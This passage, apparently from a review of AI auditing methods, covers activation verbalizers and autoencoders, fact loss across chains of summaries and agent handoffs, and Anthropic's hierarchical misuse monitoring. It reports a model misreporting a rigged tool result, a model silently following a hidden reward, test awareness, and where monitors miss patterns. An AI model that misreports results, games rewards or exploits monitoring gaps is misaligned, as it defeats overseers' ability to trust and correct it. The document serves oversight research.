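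The researchers ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be correct if it had also appeared at earlier ones. They use recurrence as a rule of thumb for judging claims. It is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources, because the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions from activations that reflect nearly the same text.

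The researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on whether a claim is true. A false claim ought to be useless for rebuilding the activation, so they tested the reconstructor by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were very noisy.

Anthropic advises users to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm them by other means. In its example, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot. Anyone with the prompt can see that the phrase isn't there. There is no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured how often those claims are false.

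### A hypothesis that another method confirmed

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising output from a tool. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

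The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that stored answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The stored answer and the tool's result both influenced the model's reply, but the stored answer influenced it more.

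This is a good use of a verbalizer, which can quickly generate hypotheses for a more laborious method to test. But the test didn't cover the texts' references to deception, which appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph provides no evidence for the claim about planning, which depends on the absence of any mention of deception at earlier tokens. That absence is weak evidence, because in the blackmail test the verbalizer's texts didn't mention the model's suspicion even at tokens right next to the words in which the model stated it.

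The second method did not determine whether the model meant to deceive, which is probably the more important question for an overseer.

### Does good reconstruction make a description true?

If nobody has tested a description separately, the main reason to believe it is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's announcement counts an explanation as good when it leads to an accurate reconstruction, though the paper warns that training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Spelled out, the argument from reconstruction to truth would go as follows:

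1. The reconstructor sees only the description, so anything it recovers about this particular activation must have come through the description.
2. It does far better than guessing the mean, so the description carries a lot of information about the activation.
3. The description carries this information through the ordinary meaning of its words and not through a private code.
4. If the ordinary meaning of a text carries information about an activation, then what the text states about the activation is true.
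5. Therefore the description is faithful.

The claims about information seem right. One can test whether the words carry that information through their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an outside model reword the descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction from a different conversation's description.

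Private codes can arise, though. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained toy autoencoders on template-generated stories and market scenes, so every activation's true content was known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoders developed false wordings that their own reconstructors relied on but an independently trained reconstructor mostly did not. Such codes are a real risk of this kind of training, but the larger autoencoders that researchers have tested seem to work mainly through plain English.

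A description can carry information about a model's internal state without being true. A clock that is always an hour slow gives complete information about the time to anyone who has learned to correct for it. Training adjusts the reconstructor to any consistent errors in the verbalizer's descriptions in much the same way.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the objection more precise by dividing a description into two parts. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the state, and may be enough to reconstruct it. The part about softening bad news *characterizes* the state by saying what it does, which is what an overseer wants to know. If someone replaced that second part with the claim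 that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the false description would score as well as the true one.

Šekrst and Geld also offer an explanation for the claim-deletion results, in which false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false ones. One would expect this if the score tracks closeness to the subject rather than truth, since both kinds of false claim should be equally useless to a score that tracked truth.

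### Tests of the objection

Denamganaï tested whether a description that identifies its activation can also be used to determine which account of the activation is true. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each candidate account into an activation, then chose the account whose result was closer to the real activation. The test was generous because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation, which a human overseer can't read.

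Against accounts of other conversations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points and 50% as chance. The size of the reconstruction errors explains why:

| Change to the description | Are its claims still true? | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
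| One claim altered | All but one | 0.06 degrees |
| Light rewording | Yes | 1.78 degrees |
| Replaced by the description of another activation | Mostly not | 23.86 degrees |

Rewording a description without changing its meaning did about thirty times as much damage as making one of its claims false.

The 60.2% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from 35 conversations and one autoencoder, and because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. Verbalizers often confabulate, so some of the claims were probably false before they were altered. In those cases, the judge was choosing between two false accounts, so even a perfect judge would have scored close to 50% on them.

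Dingeto's audit of another released autoencoder for the same family of models doesn't need that assumption. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time and checked only whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. For about 98% of the claims it didn't, although the full descriptions reconstructed the activations well. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time. The share of claims that matter to the reconstruction is therefore higher than 2%, but it seems unlikely to be most of them.

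Dingeto also found a likely reason, which is that many of the details don't seem to be in the activations, so a verbalizer that supplies them has to make them up. Simple statistical readouts recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic.

In an experiment that Denamganaï summarises, Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. After full training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal autoencoder. An AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal one. Both plausibility figures are so low that the judge may be unreliable, but the near-equal FVE is hard to reconcile with the idea that good reconstruction requires true statements.

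These results mean that reconstruction supports a much narrower conclusion. A high FVE is evidence that a description is about the right subject, but only weak evidence that any particular sentence in it is true.

### Whether verbalizers add anything to the transcript

An overseer who already has the transcript gains little from a verbalizer correctly identifying the subject. A verbalizer is worth using only if it provides information about the model that the input text doesn't.

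Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older kinds of verbalizer on models with about 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes needs no training, and LIT is the question-answering method that activation oracles extend. In a standard test, the verbalizer must give a fact related to the input, such as the currency of a country named in the text. They also gave the questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1, LIT and the text-only model both answered 64% correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. With Ministral, the text-only model answered 68% correctly and LIT 61%. Success on this test therefore can't show that the activations contributed anything.

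Li and colleagues then built a test that a verbalizer can't pass from the text alone. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, gave them prompts about those people, and asked the verbalizers, which had no access to the biographies, for each person's country, favourite food and so on. When the details fitted the stereotypes that go with a name, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the details were shuffled among the people, its accuracy was 3%. When the names and details were pure fantasy, both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

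Li and colleagues got a more worrying result when they reversed the arrangement, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not the target. The target's activations should then have contained none of these facts, yet the verbalizer gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck accounts for some of this, but the rest looks like the verbalizer reporting its own knowledge as the target's. A verbalizer that has learned something dangerous could therefore mislead an overseer who wants to know whether another model has learned it.

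Karvonen and colleagues offer a partial answer. They recreated the shuffled version of the test and applied oracles that had trained only on the original models, before those models learned about the invented people. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. In another test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internal states. The secrets appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracles could only have gotten them from the target models' internal states.

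Verbalizers can convey something beyond the input, but in these tests they were wrong much more often than right. Their answers can suggest what to investigate but aren't enough to establish a finding.

The evidence on natural language autoencoders is mixed. Anurin found that released ones largely summarise the preceding text, and that one model's reconstructor can make reasonable use of another model's descriptions. But Anthropic's verbalizer has named a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, which helps auditing agents. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so the information may have come from its own weights. Its description can still show that the model learned the motive, since the copy learned it in the same training, but it may not show whether the motive was active in a particular response.

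### Changing the description to change the behaviour

In the method's defense, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and watched what the target model did, rather than relying on reconstruction alone.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the text to fit a mouse throughout, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that one token. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

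The edit might simply have pushed the model towards the word "mouse", but the second experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt, and it apparently can't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

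Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between the state and the model's choice, but deny that they show what the state *is*. A belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to the edit in the same way. Šekrst and Geld also note that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. This seems correct, and it limits the reply. The edits support the descriptions the researchers edited, but they don't make untested descriptions more trustworthy.

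Šekrst and Geld also object that independent checks are missing where overseers most need them. Researchers can confirm a claim about a rhyme or faulty training data, but they have no known answer to check against when the claim is that a production model has hidden goals, is deliberately deceiving someone or suspects it is being tested. The study of test awareness tried to get around this by varying how suspicious the model should be, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way.

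This is a fair criticism of that evidence, but it is possible to tell the two readings apart. If the state is a suspicion of being tested, strengthening it should change what the model does when it has a chance to misbehave, whereas there is no particular reason it should if the state only registers formatting. People will be tempted to skip this test because it takes more work than reading a paragraph of English.

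### Proposed repairs

Denamganaï suggests training autoencoders to prefer true accounts over closely matched false ones, but hasn't tried it. Dingeto tried something similar, rewarding a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up because the verbalizer learned to merge and repackage its sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement in the claims.

Dingeto's own fix, RECAP, trains the target model instead. During training, small add-on predictors push the model to keep chosen content in a form that a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the activations, can read. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, this caused almost no measurable loss in the model's ability to predict text. A new verbalizer then named words from the preceding text correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. More usefully, a probe could check the verbalizer's claims,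 ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary inserted false claims chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe's accuracy was still 95% with RECAP but fell to 51%, about chance, without it.

The guarantee covers only content the developer chose in advance. For other words, the treated model did no better than the untreated one. The protection also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer maintains it. Altering the protected content barely changed the model's behaviour, so being able to read something in an activation doesn't mean the model uses it. More fundamentally, Dingeto could train on words because the text shows which words are present, but nobody has a comparable record of a model's intentions.

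In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the verbalizer's job between two models. The first tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which a reader can inspect. They improved the first model by repeatedly showing it better and worse reconstructions of the same text. On activations from Llama 3.1, their method reached a combined score for gist and detail of 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method they tried. They didn't compare it with natural language autoencoders. The model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

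A test on short summaries of patient notes, with a different grader for the judgement calls, shows what changed:

| Measure | Earlier trained verbalizers | Zhao and colleagues, before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Gave the correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |

The drop in invented names came from the two-stage design, since it appeared before the preference training. The correct name remained rare, so the method mostly leaves names out instead of inventing them. This is usually better for an overseer, who can notice a missing name but not a wrong one. The preference training reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of a model with no information, and made more than a quarter of the reconstructions in the main test heavily repetitive. Because the method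 aims to recover the input text, it does little to address the concern that verbalizers only repeat what the transcript already contains.

Šekrst and Geld want researchers who use these descriptions to test a sample of the characterizing claims by altering the state described and checking whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. The reconstructor makes this fairly easy. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score never supported the claim. If it does, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, as in the couplet experiment. Šekrst and Geld also want each report to state how often the verbalizer is wrong about things that can be checked, as a minimum estimate of how often it is wrong about the rest. Treating this rate as a minimum is an assumption, since nobody knows whether verbalizers confabulate more about reasoning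 than about text.

Finally, they would separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that characterizes it, putting each in its own field, and mark untested characterizations as hypotheses. An auditor would then read in one field that a state common in test-like prompts was active at a certain token, and in the other that the model may have suspected a test.

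## Summaries, and summaries of summaries

An auditor who wants to know what a verbalizer found in a thousand activations will usually read a summary of its descriptions, and the executive who commissioned the audit will read a summary of the auditor's report. Shortening a text loses information, and so does working from someone else's summary instead of the original. A longer summary would reduce the first loss and access to the original would reduce the second, so it helps to know which loss is larger.

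### People who summarised medical studies

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, measured the two losses separately. They took 16 abstracts from the New England Journal of Medicine, each about 2,000 characters, and paid online workers to shorten them. In the chains, one worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, a second cut that version to 500 without seeing the original, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. A comparison group wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract. Because the lengths matched, the difference between the groups shows how much was lost by working from someone else's summary.

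The chains preserved fewer facts than the direct summaries did, and the gap was widest for the most important facts. At a given length, the chains got the study's conclusion right about 25 percentage points less often. The gap was smaller for peripheral facts, such as how long the study lasted. Of the facts that survived intact in the chains at 64 characters, 29% were about the participants and 4% were conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in the direct summaries.

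One of the papers found that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries, this qualification became harder to follow as the text got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the paper. Audit findings, too, often include a raw result that means something different once the reader knows the conditions.

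Key terms tended to last longer than accurate facts. With each step, a key term that had survived so far became more likely to survive the next one, while a surviving fact became less likely to. A reviewer who skims a late summary for familiar terms could therefore miss that it misreports the result. Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than low scorers when they read the original abstract, but the difference was no longer significant when they read another worker's summary.

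Some intermediate summaries did help. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at texts written from the best summary of the previous round, most types of fact survived about as well as in direct summaries, or better. They suggest that a clear 500-character text is easier to summarise than a technical abstract four times as long, which resembles the advantage of short notes in the ledger experiment. However, the general conclusion survived less well than in direct summaries. They also identified the best summaries by comparing them with the abstract, which a reader at the end of a chain can't do.

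### Language models that retell a text

Most studies of language models use a simpler design, in which each model rewrites the previous model's text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

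They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is close to 1, texts that start out different stay different. If s is close to 0, they all end up near the same point, which Perez and colleagues call an *attractor* and whose strength they measure as 1 − s. Attractors were weakest when the models only rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, since texts quickly became inoffensive however toxic they were at first. The study didn't track facts, but this kind of drift could still matter in an audit, because if the finding is that a model writes abusive messages, a version that makes them sound mild has lost evidence.

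Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked facts as small open models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock, and there had been an explosion.

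Translation chains through French or German lost facts slowly, while chains through Thai lost them much faster. When the researchers mixed several languages and models, so that each round involved three to five translations, by the tenth round the original supported only about 5% to 8% of the claims in the text. But when they made one model's output almost deterministic and translated through French, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped. A message can therefore survive a long chain, at least when the task is to reproduce it.

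Stronger models relay facts very well. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefings of twelve facts through six hops, telling each agent to pass on everything. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts could still be recovered at the end, whichever of five message formats the agents used. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61% to 82% could be recovered. Most of the strong model's small loss came at the first step, when it converted the briefing into the required format.

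Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the weaker model's chains. The wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Accurate copying therefore does not protect a reader from an error that entered earlier. This isn't a failure of reasoning, because no agent could have worked out the right name from the message.

These experiments may also overstate how faithful models are when nobody is insisting on accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that first appeared in 2025, reran an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. The difference between these agents and others told to be as *inaccurate* as possible was not statistically significant, but the comparison was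 too noisy to show that the two groups were equally bad. The researchers also measured general similarity of meaning instead of counting facts. Still, much of the fidelity in the original study seems to have come from the instruction. People who ask for an audit summary usually want it to be short and to bring out what matters, which gives the writer much more freedom than a request for an accurate copy.

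A reader at the end of the chain may not notice the damage. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that people considered text more polished and credible after it had passed through a chain of AI models, although it gave them worse factual information. Repeated rewriting can also make tentative claims sound firmer, as Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'*.

### When the writer is still working things out

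In all these experiments, the first writer starts with a finished message. An auditor often starts with transcripts and has to work out what they mean, and an AI auditor may run out of room for its record along the way. Agents deal with this through *compaction*, which replaces the record so far with a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a prompt that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI has used to request "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". In a long task, a later summary may be based partly on an earlier one.

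*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested how this affects knowledge that agents have to discover for themselves, using 56 small text-based games, or *worlds*, with hidden rules. In each attempt, or *life*, an agent reads a screen, replies with a few actions and sees the result, repeating this until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. A row of five marks shows how far the agent has got, but the agent isn't told what the goal is.

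Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and an agent never gets the same version twice in a row, so a note has to pass on the rules rather than a list of winning moves. The rules fit in the available space, because the designer of each world stated them all in at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without any note and in 95.8% with the designer's note. If an agent with 300 characters fails to pass on the rules, neither the length limit nor the difficulty of following the rules is enough to explain the failure.

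Liu compared six conditions, the middle four of which are sequences of eight lives:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The records of all lives so far |
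| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Everything, since one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | The rules themselves |

Solo and Oracle show how well a model does when it knows nothing and when it knows all the rules. The *handoff loss* is the gap between Memory and Relay, or how much better an agent does with its whole history than a chain of agents does with notes. The other two conditions split that loss into three parts.

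Memory and Record relay both provide every screen and action from earlier lives, but in Record relay a new agent reads about them instead of having played them. The difference between their scores is the cost of changing the agent. Record relay and Compaction relay draw on the same evidence, but in Compaction relay the evidence has to pass through 300 characters, so that difference is the cost of summarising once. Compaction relay and Relay have the same length limit, the same request to the writer and the same kind of reader. They differ only in whether the writer can see the earlier lives or just the last note about them, and this gives the cost of summarising summaries. If M, F, C and R are the average scores in Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay, then

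M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

All six models had a handoff loss. Averaged over all the worlds a model played, between 19% and 48% of what it gained from its own history was lost when passed on through notes. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life, and for the other two, about as well as a single agent in its second or third. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 74% of its later lives when it kept its memory and in 57% when it depended on notes.

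Liu ran all four sequences for three models, in each case on the ten worlds where that model's loss was largest:

| Model | Total loss | From changing the agent | From summarising once | From summarising summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

*Average loss in marks out of five, over lives five to eight. A negative number means that the new agents did better.*

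Replacing the agent caused no measurable drop in performance. New agents that read the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played those lives, and Astra's new agents did slightly better. The record left out the first agent's reasoning, so the screens and actions were apparently enough for the new agents to work from.

Summarising once caused a clear loss, but the two stronger models lost more from summarising summaries. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of Sol's loss and 82% of Astra's, although the next player still got only 300 characters. Terra recovered 40%, apparently because a weaker model also makes worse use of a full record.

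The two high percentages probably overstate the effect somewhat. Astra's new agents did better than the old one, which makes the total loss smaller and each part a larger share of it. If we count only the two losses from summarising, repeated summarising accounts for 60% of Astra's loss and 69% of Sol's. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses also favours worlds where the chain did badly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, which avoids this selection, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

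### How a rule disappears

One of the worlds shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no on-screen explanation of the rules. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one other move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops.

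To see what happens to such a rule, take a simplified version with one lamp and one dial. Suppose that off, dim, bright and blinking call for settings 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the first four lives go like this:

| Life | Lamp | Dial setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | 3 | Operation completed |
| 2 | Dim | 3 | Everything stopped |
| 3 | Dim | 2 | Operation completed |
| 4 | Off | 2 | Everything stopped |

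After the first life, a sensible note would recommend setting the dial to 3. The lamp stayed bright throughout, so the writer has little reason to mention it. The second agent follows the advice and fails. It knows the lamp was dim, but not that the lamp had been bright when 3 worked. It might conclude that 3 is wrong or that it acted too slowly, and warn its successor about both. The third agent tries 2, succeeds and recommends 2, but the fourth follows that advice and fails.

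Every writer drew a reasonable conclusion from what it could see. But the observation that a bright lamp went with setting 3 was lost at the first hop, before anyone knew it was important. A writer with all four records can compare the two successes, notice that the setting changed with the lamp, and explain both failures. That writer can also guess that an unlit lamp calls for setting 1, which no agent has tried yet.

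Liu found a similar pattern in the real notes. On one world, Sol's relay notes accumulated guesses about what had ended each life, whereas the writers who could see the full record found the rule. Across the worlds, a fact that Sol stated correctly in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact was added in the next note only 14% of the time. The chain preserved conclusions well, much as in Zeng's experiment, but rarely reached new ones. On the worlds Liu graded this way, Sol stated 24% of the facts correctly in late notes in the ordinary relay and 47% when it could see the record.

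The size of the loss also fits this explanation. On worlds that Sol could solve within two lives when it kept its memory, it lost almost nothing in the relay (0.03 marks). It lost 0.62 marks on worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 on those that took longer or that it never solved. Weaker models lost most on worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model therefore still loses marks, but on harder worlds that it has only just become able to learn.

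### Better instructions or better access

One might hope to fix this by telling the writer to keep the evidence. Liu tried three such requests with Sol on its ten worst worlds:

| How the agent wrote the note | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – |
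| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | – | – | 3.49 |
| Ordinary request, with access to the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 |

*Average marks out of five. With its memory intact, Sol averaged 4.24 on these worlds.*

None of the requests helped nearly as much as access to the record, and two of them did worse than an ordinary note of the same length. With only ten worlds and one model, small differences such as 1.65 against 1.98 could easily be due to chance. Still, it is fairly clear why structure alone wouldn't help. A ledger has a place for open questions, but the first agent in the example had no open question about the lamp to put there.

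Longer notes helped, probably because they can include observations whose meaning nobody has worked out yet. Sol's ordinary notes at 1,500 characters did slightly better than its 300-character notes written from the record, and increasing the length to 3,000 brought no further gain. An organisation that can't keep the full record can therefore get part of its benefit from longer summaries.

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working memory and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a review of methods for compressing agents' memory, points to the same weakness in systems that archive only summaries, since nobody can recover what the summaries left out if the original text is gone.

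*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a method that has a second model look for the source of each entry in a new summary and deletes entries without one. This should remove many inventions, but it can't add missing observations. The method also accepts the previous summary as a source, so an invention that gets through once could count as supported in the next summary.

### A two-level system in use

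Anthropic uses summaries of summaries to look for misuse of its models. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company monitors the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing. The report rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions so a person can look them up.

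The second level exists because some misuse is invisible in a single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern across many requests shows which it is, and a model can't fit all the original interactions into its context.

Anthropic's staff checked the first level of summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. These are good results for a single summary, but if the same rates applied to a user with 300 interactions, the model writing the report would receive about 12 summaries that were too inaccurate for that decision and 6 that were too incomplete.

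The evidence for the second level is weaker. Sumers and colleagues say that reports on users are harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences. A reviewer read each report first and, if it seemed to show a violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but gave no figure. They also compared the harm ratings with the reviewers' decisions but did not publish the results. This procedure tests reports that seemed to show a violation reasonably well, but it provides much less information about harmful users whose reports looked innocent, because reviewers had no reason to read those users' interactions.

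Liu's result suggests that such misses might occur when the detail connecting a user's interactions looks trivial in each of them. The first summary may omit it every time, leaving no pattern to find at the second level. Anthropic tells the model to watch for harms beyond those on its list, and the system did flag attempts to buy components for explosives, which the list didn't cover. But a single interaction can reveal such an attempt, so this success doesn't test whether the system can detect a pattern that shows only across interactions.

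The system does avoid the worst feature of Liu's relay. Its chain stays two summaries deep however long someone uses the product, and the first summary is always made directly from the original interaction.

### What carries over to audit reports

None of these experiments used an audit report, and there are good reasons to expect different numbers from one. Liu's worlds have fixed rules that fit into 300 characters, while auditors usually have pages to fill and study models whose behaviour varies from run to run. Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss applies to real work. The medical experiment used lay people and ended with text of 64 characters, shorter than most headlines. The retelling studies ran for up to 100 rounds, far more than the few hops in a typical audit.

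People might also lose less than models do. In the human experiment that Liu's design follows, each player had two lives in an unfamiliar video game and then left a message for the next player. These chains of players learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu's agents had one life each and faced a new layout each time, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds.

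The pattern of which findings are most at risk seems likely to carry over. If a single transcript shows that a model deleted a file and lied about it, the first reader can understand and record the finding, and a competent chain of interpreters should preserve it fairly well. The main danger is then ordinary compression, which drops exact values, edge cases and exceptions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), and an auditor's whole finding may be one of those exceptions.

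A pattern spread over many transcripts is more easily lost in summaries. Suppose a model skips a safety check only when the user mentions a deadline and no supervisor is copied in. An auditor who sees one skipped check might attribute it to carelessness and leave out the deadline. If five auditors each summarise their own batch this way, the person who combines the five summaries will report occasional carelessness, though they could find the pattern by reading the transcripts.

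Writing from the record also has a limit, because a long record can overwhelm its reader, as in the ledger experiment. Liu's experiment didn't reach that limit, since a strong model can read eight lives of at most 60 moves in full. Many audits produce far more text. When the record is too long, the person or model writing the final report will have to work mostly from summaries and choose which transcripts to reopen, and the summaries will influence that choice.

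## How an unverified claim comes to look verified

A small edit can hide the fact that a claim is unverified. Suppose an auditor's notes read "The developer told us the model had no internet access, which we haven't confirmed", and the report reads "The model had no internet access". The claim may well be true, but the report's reader can't tell that it rests only on the developer's word.

How much confidence does the shortened sentence deserve? If v is the share of such bare claims that someone has in fact checked, then

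P(true | bare claim) = v × P(true | checked) + (1 − v) × P(true | unchecked).

Suppose checked claims are right 99% of the time and unchecked claims 70% of the time. If half of the claims not labeled "verified" or "unverified" were checked, then these unlabeled claims are right about 85% of the time. A reader who assumes they were all checked expects one error in a hundred claims but gets about fifteen. If writers usually keep the word "verified" but tend to drop "unverified", the error rate is higher, because most unlabeled claims are then unchecked.

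### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon called the underlying process *uncertainty absorption*. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) says it occurs when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and pass on the inferences "instead of the evidence itself". March and Simon's example is an office that turns questionnaires into statistical tables. Someone who receives only the tables can check whether they are consistent with each other and with other reports, but must otherwise trust whoever compiled them. That trust rests mainly on what the recipient knows about the source and its biases.

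Organisations need this because few people have time for the questionnaires. Hansen and Borch, drawing on 182 finance industry interviews, add that it can replace one uncertainty with another. A trading firm's model may make the market more predictable while leaving staff unable to explain the model's predictions.

The recipient March and Simon describe at least knows that someone edited the tables. When a report no longer shows whether a statement was verified, the reader may not even know that the statement is an inference, or who made it.

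Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe how software can make an unverified claim look verified. An AI agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task and gets the answer "High risk". The tool is only another language model giving its opinion, but the software records the answer as an observation, as it would the result of a database query. Romanchuk and Bondar want developers to label each tool by whether it observes the world, calculates from observations or generates statements, and never to count a generated statement as an observation. They present no experiments. The distinction is useful for an audit but too coarse, because verbalizers, grading models and AI auditors all generate statements, and an overseer needs to know whether people have confirmed each one.

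### Four versions of one note

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens to decisions when the status disappears. An AI monitor had to approve or refuse an action after reading the request and a short note. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. The request stayed the same while the note varied:

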